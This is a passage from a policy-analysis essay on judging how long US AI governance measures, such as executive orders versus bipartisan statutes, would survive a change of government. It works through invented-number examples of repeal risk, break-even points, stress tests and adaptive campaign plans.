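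Some Republicans support strong measures of other kinds. Senator Josh Hawley has introduced legislation that would make AI developers and operators liable for harm, according to MeriTalk. The National Law Review also lists the AI Kill Switch Act as a bipartisan proposal. Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to begin with a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. If a party's leaders make such a demand central to their campaign, the other party has a reason to oppose even milder versions.

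### Policies the tests would have misjudged

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 is the best-known false alarm. No Republican voted for the final bill, and most Republican voters opposed it. Yet the last Republican repeal bill of summer 2017 failed in the Senate, 49 to 51.

The law did better on the test of costly repeal. By 2017 millions of people had insurance through it, and hospitals and state governments relied on its money. But its main benefits began only in 2014. If Barack Obama had lost the 2012 election to Mitt Romney, who had promised to repeal the law, opponents could have acted before most of those groups had benefits to lose.

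In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, written in 2013 before the fate of the Affordable Care Act was known, Patashnik and Zelizer argued that scholars had paid too little attention to how fragile inherited policies can be. They described a reform's power to change later politics as "contingent, conditional, and contested". The delay before the Affordable Care Act's benefits arrived shows one way that timing can weaken this power, and the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay could create a similar risk.

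Other laws that most of the minority party opposed have also survived, as the Affordable Care Act has. Curry and Lee identified ten priorities on which the majority party got most of what it wanted, although most of the minority party opposed it and none of the minority's top leaders supported it. Nine were laws, including the Medicare drug benefit, the Family and Medical Leave Act and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms. Congress has repealed none of the nine outright, but it let a crime law's ban on some semi-automatic weapons expire in 2004 and loosened Dodd-Frank in 2018.

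The tenth was a House budget rule, which did not need a president's signature. Republicans replaced it as soon as they next won the House. For these ten policies, the difficulty of repeal predicted survival better than the original votes did.

Nine laws are too few for a precise estimate. Even if each had a 28% chance of repeal, there would be a 5% chance that none were repealed. Still, the record suggests that the 50% value for *r* is too high for statutes, and it should be used only for policies that one office can end.

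Broad agreement between the parties has also disappeared over time. In 2006 the Senate voted 98–0 to renew the Voting Rights Act, which made some states and counties get federal approval before changing their election rules. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula for choosing those places, which ended the policy in practice. When the House passed a bill to restore the system in 2021, no Republican voted for it. The loss of agreement prevented Congress from repairing the policy, and nobody could have predicted that loss from the 2006 vote.

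Two earlier reforms show why votes should be considered together with the test of how hard a policy would be to repeal. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and simplified the tax code in 1986, each time with support from both parties. Airlines then built new routes and businesses around deregulation, and the agency that had set fares closed. The tax reform created no similar group of defenders, and later Congresses raised the top rate and added new tax breaks.

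Agreement between the parties on AI has also weakened in places. Friedler and Selbst write that earlier administrations, including Trump's first, generally accepted that promoting AI should go with concern about its harms. In their view, AI policy had become a partisan battleground by 2025, though the rules for government use of AI were largely an exception.

Opposition to data centres could also become partisan. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia in 2026, ending long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). If those governors make restrictions a Democratic cause, Republican voters who now oppose a local data centre may change their minds. An analyst should therefore date each score and repeat the tests when a presidential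 candidate or party platform takes up the issue.

### Do the tests reward weak policies?

The main objection to these tests is that both parties can easily tolerate a policy that requires little of anyone. The government-use rules bind federal agencies and allow exemptions. The testing centre relies on voluntary agreements. A Republican co-led the original version of the FRONTIER Act but had not joined the stronger version by early December. An analyst who kept only policies that passed the tests might end up with durable policies that barely reduce the risks from AI.

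The best approach is to score a policy's durability, value and chance of adoption separately. The next example uses invented numbers to compare a rule that makes companies publish their safety plans with a law that makes them get a licence before releasing powerful models.

| | Publication rule | Licensing law |
|---|---|---|
| Value while it works | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of survival | 90% | 60% |
| Value × survival | 1.8 | 6.0 |
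| Chance of adoption | 60% | 10% |
| Value × survival × adoption | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The publication rule is more durable, but the licensing law is worth more than three times as much if both are already in force. The publication rule is ahead again once the chance of adoption is included. If the licensing law's chance of adoption rose to 20%, its total would be 1.2, slightly higher than the publication rule's. A single "robustness" mark would show none of this. It also wouldn't show counterfactual persistence, which may be low for the publication rule because another Congress would probably adopt something similar.

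Separate scores only partly answer the objection, because value and durability affect each other. Sponsors often weaken a bill to win votes from the other party, and insulating an office from hostile officials can make it less effective. The analyst should therefore score each complete version of a policy for both value and durability. A licensing law with mandatory testing, for example, should be scored separately from a version that lets companies opt out, because nobody has proposed a law that combines the first version's value with the second's durability.

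A strong policy that only one party supports may still be worth pursuing if advanced AI could arrive before that party next loses power, so analysts should not require every goal to pass these tests.

Sponsors can sometimes keep the contested and uncontested parts of a goal separate. Congress could give the testing centre a permanent legal basis in one law and create the power to block models in another, so that repealing the second would leave the first in place. The budget office took a similar precaution in its 2025 memo, writing the requirements so that if a judge blocked one, agencies would still have to follow the rest.

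## Whether the added detail is worth its cost

Durability scores, survival formulas and election branches all take time, and they often would not change which goal the analyst chooses. They are worth the effort when they could cause a rank reversal, which is a change in which goal ranks highest in the screen. A small screen with invented numbers shows when this happens.

### A screen with two goals

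Suppose a charity can campaign for either an executive order or a bipartisan statute that would make developers test their most powerful models. If it is in force when advanced AI arrives, the order is worth 10 and the statute only 7, because the statute's sponsors weakened it to win votes. Either policy would start in January 2027, and advanced AI arrives in two years, before any change of president, or in eight.

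A capability-focused matrix gives the order 10 and the statute 7 in both columns, so the order wins under every decision rule.

Now let the government change. The chance of at least one hostile turnover by year eight is 80%, the earlier figure for two presidential elections. After a hostile turnover, the chance of repeal is 70% for the order and 10% for the statute. In the eight-year scenario, their values fall to

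order: 10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 4.4

statute: 7 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.1) = 6.44.

| Goal | AI in two years | AI in eight years | Expected value if both are equally likely | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 10 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| Bipartisan statute | 7 | 6.44 | 6.72 | 6.44 |

The order still has the higher expected value when the two scenarios are equally likely, but the statute now has the better worst case. A charity that required every goal to score at least 5 in both columns would also reject the order.

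Let *p* be the probability that AI arrives in two years. The two goals have the same expected value when

10*p* + 4.4(1 − *p*) = 7*p* + 6.44(1 − *p*).

This simplifies to 3*p* = 2.04(1 − *p*), so *p* = 2.04 / 5.04, or about 40%. Below that break-even point, the statute has the higher expected value. A charity that puts the chance of early arrival at 70% can choose the order without studying elections more closely, because the break-even point would rise only to 61% even with a 93% chance of a hostile turnover and a 90% chance that the new president then revokes the order.

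The example leaves out the ordinary hazard, but including a hazard of 2% a year for both policies would only lower the break-even point from 40% to 38%. The chance of adoption matters much more. If the charity has a 90% chance of getting the order but only a 40% chance of getting the statute, the eight-year scores become 4.0 and 2.6, and the order scores higher in both columns. The statute stays ahead in the eight-year scenario only if it is at least 68% as likely to be adopted as the order.

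### A goal that politics cannot rescue

Suppose the charity is also considering a voluntary pledge by AI companies to publish their test results, worth 4 if they keep it. Even if the pledge were certain to last, it would score 4 in both columns, well below the statute's 7 and 6.44. The statute does better than the pledge in every scenario, which decision theorists call dominance.

The analyst can drop the pledge without estimating how a new government would treat it. No policy has more than a 100% chance of survival, so a goal's value before any political discount is the most it can score. The analyst can sensibly compare that maximum with a pessimistic score for the rival. Even if the statute had a 50% chance of repeal instead of 10%, it would score 4.2 in the eight-year scenario, which is still higher than the pledge's maximum.

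This shortcut assumes that the charity can pursue only one goal and that the goals are equally easy to achieve. If the companies were almost certain to sign the pledge and Congress would probably reject the statute, the pledge could be the better choice, so the analyst would have to keep it in the screen.

### What the extra cells cost

A screen with five goals and four capability scenarios has 20 cells. Either party can hold each of the presidency, the House and the Senate, so adding party control multiplies the cells by eight, to 160. Recording party control at two dates gives 64 combinations and 1,280 cells. At ten minutes a cell, the work grows from just over three hours to 27 hours and then to 213 hours, or more than five working weeks.

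Many of those cells would have the same score. For example, control of the House has little effect on whether a new president revokes an executive order. But deciding which cells to merge also takes judgement.

Convergence Analysis describes two attempts to handle large numbers of combinations in AI scenario work. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts about each parameter, then used a computer to reduce millions of combinations to four scenarios that matched clusters of the experts' answers. Those scenarios are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts. Clarke and colleagues instead drew a diagram of how 26 parameters affect one another and the risk of catastrophe. An analyst can use it to trace a policy's effect on that risk directly, but Convergence Analysis considers the approach fragile because the diagram takes a lot of work to set up and the real causes are probably too complex for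 it to capture. A large election tree would have much the same weaknesses.

More detail can also make a result look more precise than it is. The order's score of 4.4 comes from an 80% chance of turnover and a 70% chance of repeal. But the American record since 1948 is compatible with a turnover chance from 56% to 93%, and the chance of repeal might reasonably be from 50% to 90%. With those ranges, the order's score could be anywhere from 1.6 to 7.2.

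The errors also don't cancel out as the number of cells grows, because the same few estimates affect most cells. An analyst who puts the chance of hostile turnover at 80% when it is 56% will undervalue every fragile policy in every late-arrival scenario. Hundreds of cells might then seem to support the same conclusion when all depend on one mistaken number.

A charity's board can check the two-goal table in a few minutes, but it could not check 1,280 cells. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) describes a large firm that had paid a supplier for a complex model of how advertising affected its market share. The supplier ran courses to explain the model, but none of the firm's analysts interviewed by Armstrong's team could say how it worked.

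People may also trust a complicated analysis more because it is complicated. Green and Armstrong cite an experiment in which 200 people with postgraduate degrees rated a research paper's abstract more highly when it included an irrelevant sentence with an equation. A board may therefore question an elaborate tree less than a simple table, even though the tree has more places where an error could go unnoticed.

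### Evidence from simple and complex forecasts

Green and Armstrong found 32 papers containing 97 comparisons of the accuracy of simple and complex forecasting methods. In 81 of them (84%), the simple method was about as accurate as the complex one or more accurate. In the 25 papers that measured the difference, errors from complex methods were 27% larger on average.

Green and Armstrong count a method as simple if the people using the forecast can understand it, however many variables it has. Their results therefore don't suggest that adding an election variable makes a screen less accurate, though they are a reason to worry about a tree that the charity's board cannot follow.

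The review has other limits. Green and Armstrong decided for themselves which methods were complex, and they call their assessments crude. Of the 97 comparisons, 62 involved extrapolating past data, such as sales figures, and only four tested methods that rely on human judgement, which supplies most of a policy screen's inputs.

Their findings on how to split up a problem are more useful. Forecasting the parts separately tends to help when they have different causes and there is good information about each. Multiplying the parts together can also multiply their errors. The survival calculation multiplies the chance of a hostile turnover by the chance of repeal. This split is reasonable because election results and revoked orders provide separate evidence. It would be harder to justify splitting repeal further into the chances that a new president cares about the policy, that advisers draft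 a revocation and that the president signs it, since there is hardly any data on those steps.

Research on American presidential elections suggests that extra variables can improve forecasts if the method for combining them is simple. Andreas Graefe put all 27 distinct variables from nine established forecasting models into one model that weighted them equally. According to Green and Armstrong, its error was 48% lower than the typical original model's and 29% lower than the best one's. This supports using a short list of equally weighted tests to judge a policy's durability, although nobody has checked whether the result also holds for repeals.

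In another experiment, Green asked people to act out the opposing sides in eight conflicts and used their decisions as forecasts. The errors were 47% smaller than those of game theory experts. In a later study, people who only thought about each side's role did little better than guessing. To estimate the chance of repeal, an analyst could therefore give former officials from the rival party a list of inherited AI policies and ask them to act out a new administration's first month.

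More recent evidence favours complex methods in some settings. Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022), in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, discuss a competition to forecast 42,840 series of Walmart sales data. Machine learning methods clearly beat simpler statistical ones, for the first time in this series of competitions. Alroomi and colleagues asked 73 forecasting experts why. Only 17 replied, and they most often attributed the result to the particular dataset.

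The Walmart result suggests that complexity can help when there is plenty of data. An analyst of American AI policy has only 20 presidential elections since 1948 and one full test of what a hostile president does to a wide range of AI policies. With so little data, a complicated model would mostly reflect its designer's assumptions.

### Four levels of detail

An analyst can add turnover to a screen without building a full tree. The table compares four options for the screen with five goals and four capability scenarios.

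| Level | What the analyst does | New work | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail flag | Marks whether each goal would probably survive a hostile turnover | 5 judgements | How valuable the goal is, and whether AI arrives before the turnover |
| Survival multiplier | Multiplies each value by the chance that the policy lasts until AI arrives | About 9 estimates: a turnover chance for each scenario and a repeal chance for each goal | How uncertain the estimates are, and how AI progress might affect elections |
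| Stress test of the leading goals | Changes the main inputs for the top two or three goals and checks whether the winner changes | About 10 further estimates | Goals already dropped, and risks that nobody thought to vary |
| Full tree | Gives each combination of election results its own branch | Up to 1,280 cells | Events outside the tree, such as a president's change of mind |

In the two-goal example, the order would fail a flag and the statute would pass. If the charity kept only the goals that passed, it would drop the order even if it were sure AI would arrive in two years, in which case the order is worth 10 and the statute 7. A flag is better used as a prompt to look more closely at a goal than as a reason to reject it.

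The survival multiplier produces the eight-year values of 4.4 and 6.44, so it is enough to find the break-even point of 40%. The stress test below shows how much that point depends on each estimate. Each row changes one input and keeps the rest the same.

| Input | Range tested | Break-even chance of early arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hostile turnover by year eight | 56% to 93% | 15% to 49% |
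| Chance of repeal for the order | 50% to 90% | 13% to 55% |
| Chance of repeal for the statute | 20% to 5% | 33% to 44% |
| Value of the statute while in force | 6 to 8 | 22% to 60% |

If the charity thinks early and late arrival are equally likely, the order is the better choice whenever the break-even point is below 50%. That holds across the whole range of turnover chances, so a better election forecast would not change the decision. The statute would be better only if the order's chance of repeal were above 82% or the statute were worth more than 7.5.

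An error of half a point in the statute's value could change the charity's choice, and that value is not a political estimate. Before spending a week on election branches, the analyst should probably spend a day asking technical experts how much weaker the statute's tests would be than the order's.

A full tree is most likely to be useful when events depend on one another, such as when fast AI progress changes how people vote. Even then, it is often enough to give each AI scenario its own probability of a change of power, which takes much less work than drawing every branch.

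### When to stop adding detail

A reasonable stopping rule is to add detail only while it could plausibly change how the goals rank. To apply it, the analyst finds the gap between the leading goal and its closest rival, then checks whether the next piece of detail could close it.

If early and late arrival are equally likely, the order leads the statute by 7.2 to 6.72, or 0.48 points. Adding party control of the House and Senate would mainly affect the statute's score. Even if repeal became impossible, the statute's eight-year score would rise only from 6.44 to 7, adding 0.28 to its expected value. That is less than the order's lead, so no detail about Congress could put the statute ahead by making repeal less likely, and the analyst can stay with 20 cells instead of moving to 160.

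Research into what the likely presidential candidates have promised could change the result, because it might raise the estimated chance of the order's repeal from 70% to above 82%. The analyst should do that research first, and can stop if the estimate stays well below 82%.

The answer also depends on the decision rule. If the charity cares most about the worst case, the statute scores 6.44 against the order's 4.4, and the order can match it only if its chance of repeal is below about 45%. In that case, the analyst should look for evidence that a hostile president would leave the order in place.

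The stopping rule can miss reversals that occur only when two changes are combined. The order stays ahead if the analyst raises only its chance of repeal to 78%, or only the statute's value to 7.3. If both changes are right, the statute wins by 7.01 to 6.88. The analyst should therefore test a few plausible combinations before stopping, especially when the leading goals have close scores.

CFG used a similar idea when it grouped possible AI futures into about ten stories. It created a separate story only if changing one parameter within a group would make a meaningful difference to the decisions a policymaker faces. It also left out futures in which powerful models are free to download but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it thought these futures unlikely.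 An analyst who leaves out a scenario for lack of space should record the omission, because the scenario might have changed the ranking.

### Searching thousands of futures for failures

Robust decision making is a more systematic way to look for rank reversals. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed it after long arguments about military simulations. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, RAND staff who doubted combat models challenged colleagues who favoured them to predict the coming war. The colleagues declined, saying the models were for insight rather than prediction. Robust decision making is meant to make such models useful even when nobody trusts their predictions. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

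The people who have to make the decision first agree on their aims, their options and the main uncertainties. Analysts then run each option through thousands of simulated futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. The group uses the results to improve the options, and the analysts test them again.

Analysts often measure failure by regret, which is the gap between an option's score and the best score available in the same future. In the two-goal example, the order has no regret if AI arrives early and 2.04 points if it arrives late. The statute has 3 points of regret in the early case and none in the late one. Minimising the largest possible regret therefore favours the order, although the best-worst-case rule favours the statute. Adding turnover thus reverses the ranking under one cautious rule but not the other.

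In the scenario discovery part of the method, an algorithm looks for a short description that covers most of the futures where an option fails and few of those where it succeeds. Suppose a computer generates futures in which AI arrives in eight years, the chance of a hostile turnover is anywhere from 50% to 100%, and the order's chance of repeal is anywhere from 0% to 100%. All values within each range are equally common, and the statute's chance of repeal stays at 10%.

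The order scores lower than the statute in 51% of these futures. Its chance of repeal is above 50% in 91% of the futures where it scores lower, and it scores lower in 94% of the futures where its chance of repeal is above 50%. A charity could use this result without a precise election forecast, since it mainly has to judge whether a hostile president would be more likely than not to revoke the order. The analyst chose the ranges to explore what might happen, not to show how likely each future is, so the 51% is not a forecast that the order will lose.

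An early RAND study of climate policy did this on a larger scale. The researchers compared a carbon tax alone with the tax plus subsidies for cleaner technology. They used a model with 30 uncertain inputs and tested both policies in 1,611 futures consistent with past economic data. The tax alone did better when new technologies spread easily and climate damage was low, while the combination did better in most other conditions. They then used a computer to search for futures that would contradict this conclusion and found no plausible ones.

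These methods take a lot of work to set up, because someone first has to build a model of how the options work. A model also covers only the uncertainties its designers include. If the government never changes in the model, running it a million times will not show how easily a new government could revoke an executive order. A small screen with one rough estimate of turnover would be better for judging that risk than a huge simulation without one.

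### Plans with triggers

The charity may not have to choose one goal for the whole eight years. An adaptive plan sets out what to do now, which signs to watch for and what to do if they appear. Under such a plan, the charity could campaign for the order now and later try to get Congress to write it into law.

Suppose this second campaign has a 50% chance of replacing the order with the 7-point statute before the next president takes office. The plan is still worth 10 if AI arrives in two years, assuming the order stays in force until then. In the eight-year scenario it is worth the average of 6.44 and 4.4, which is 5.42. If both scenarios are equally likely, its expected value is 7.71, compared with 7.2 for the order alone and 6.72 for the statute alone. The plan beats the statute alone if the chance of early arrival is above 25%, while the order alone does so only above 40%.

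The statute alone still has the better worst case. The example leaves out the cost of running two campaigns and the possibility that winning the order makes Congress less interested in a statute because legislators think the problem is solved.

The trigger has to come early enough to leave time to protect an order. A president's inauguration is a clear sign that the order is at risk, but it may come too late. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Joe Biden's AI order about six months before Donald Trump did so, which is a short time to pass a law, particularly during an election campaign. A better trigger might be a leading candidate's first promise to revoke the order, which could come a year or more before the vote. Earlier signs produce more false alarms, since many candidates lose and some winners don't keep their promises.

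The people running the plan should write down the trigger and the response in advance. For example, they could commit to moving half the campaign budget to the statute if either party's likely nominee promises to revoke the order. The promise would then set the date on which someone has to act. A vaguer instruction, such as "review the strategy if the politics get worse", would be easy to ignore.

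### What climate researchers learned by adding politics

Climate researchers have faced a similar choice about how much politics to include. To compare policies, they use integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy use and the climate. These models are good at estimating what a carbon tax would do if it stayed in place, but a government might drop it. In 2018, France cancelled a planned rise in fuel taxes after weeks of protest. In *Climate policy models need to get real about people*, Peng, Iyer and colleagues called for models that could predict how societies and political systems would respond.

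According to *Climate futures require politics*, the models behind the scenarios used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, still lack a systematic treatment of political development. This includes the quality of institutions, the rule of law and whether countries stay at peace.

Some researchers have added politics to individual models. *Feasible climate policies in a democracy with a climate-denying party* (2024) describes a model in which voters respond partly to the economy and one or more parties strongly oppose climate policy, so a change in voting can end a policy abruptly. This fairly simple addition had a large effect on the results. That is encouraging for the use of a survival multiplier, since it suggests that a little political detail can capture something important.

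In *The effect of near-term policy choices on long-term greenhouse gas transformation pathways*, Isley, Lempert and colleagues (2015) studied how a policy can change its own chances of survival. They simulated firms that invest in technology and form political coalitions, which influence how strictly future governments limit emissions. Emissions fell faster in the long run if the government returned carbon-pricing revenue to firms in proportion to their market share, which gave them a reason to defend the policy.

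Under a purely economic model, it might be better to use the money another way, such as cutting other taxes, because payments linked to market share encourage firms to produce more. The political model gives a reason to make the payments anyway. For AI, the equivalent might be a testing law that gives developers a certificate that large customers require. A fixed repeal probability would leave out the certificate's effect on the chance of repeal, so the analyst should score the law with and without the certificate as separate goals.

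These climate results come from simulations and depend on assumptions about how voters and firms behave. Climate policy also has to last for decades. Over 30 years, the United States holds seven or eight presidential elections, and a policy is almost certain to face a hostile government at some point, so an analyst could assume that it will. Advanced AI might arrive in two years or in eight, so an AI policy may or may not have to survive a hostile government before it is needed. The timing of elections therefore matters more than it does for climate policy.

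### If advanced AI arrives before the next president

Someone who expects advanced AI very soon might object that later elections don't matter. In the two-goal example, the objection is correct if AI is certain to arrive in two years and the policy matters only on the day it arrives. The order is then worth 10 and the statute 7, and the analyst can ignore the 2028 election.

The objection is weaker if the arrival date is uncertain. Someone who thinks early arrival has a 35% chance may reasonably call it a serious possibility and plan for it, but at that probability the statute has the higher expected value.

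Policies may also have to keep working after advanced AI arrives, since developers will presumably keep releasing new models that a government will need to test. Suppose AI arrives in January 2029, just before a new president could take office, and a testing policy has to be in force four years later to be useful. With a 55% chance of a hostile turnover in 2029, the order's value falls to 10 × (1 − 0.55 × 0.7), or 6.15. The statute's value falls only to 6.6, so the statute is worth more even though AI arrived early.

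This reversal depends on how much of the benefit comes later. If the first few months after AI arrives determine whether the transition goes well, the order's higher initial value should get more weight. The analyst should therefore ask both when AI will arrive and how long a policy has to last afterward.

Short timelines make a full election tree harder to justify. If only one presidential election falls before the policy has had its intended effect, the analyst needs only the probability of a change of power and a probability of repeal for each leading goal, rather than a tree that runs to 2040.

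### If political forecasts are too weak to use

Another objection is that nobody can forecast politics well enough to put it in a screen, least of all the chance that a new president will end a particular AI policy.

Leaving politics out still involves a forecast. To give the order a 10 in the eight-year column is to assume that it is certain to survive, and the American record gives strong reasons to doubt this. It would also be odd to accept a guess about when advanced AI will arrive but reject an estimate of party change because it comes from only 20 elections.

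The analyst may not need an accurate forecast. If early arrival has a 30% chance, the order has the higher expected value as long as its chance of repeal after a hostile turnover is below 61%. The charity only has to judge whether the chance of repeal is above or below 61%, which is easier than deciding whether it is 70% or 75%. For an order that the likely opposition candidate has promised to revoke, the answer may be obvious. Several people can estimate the chance independently and take a simple average, since Green and Armstrong found little evidence that more complicated ways of combining forecasts do better.

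Sometimes the plausible range will include the break-even point, and no available evidence will narrow it. The result is then a tie, which a 1,280-cell tree would not break because it would be built on the same uncertain estimate. The charity can choose the cheaper goal or an adaptive plan.
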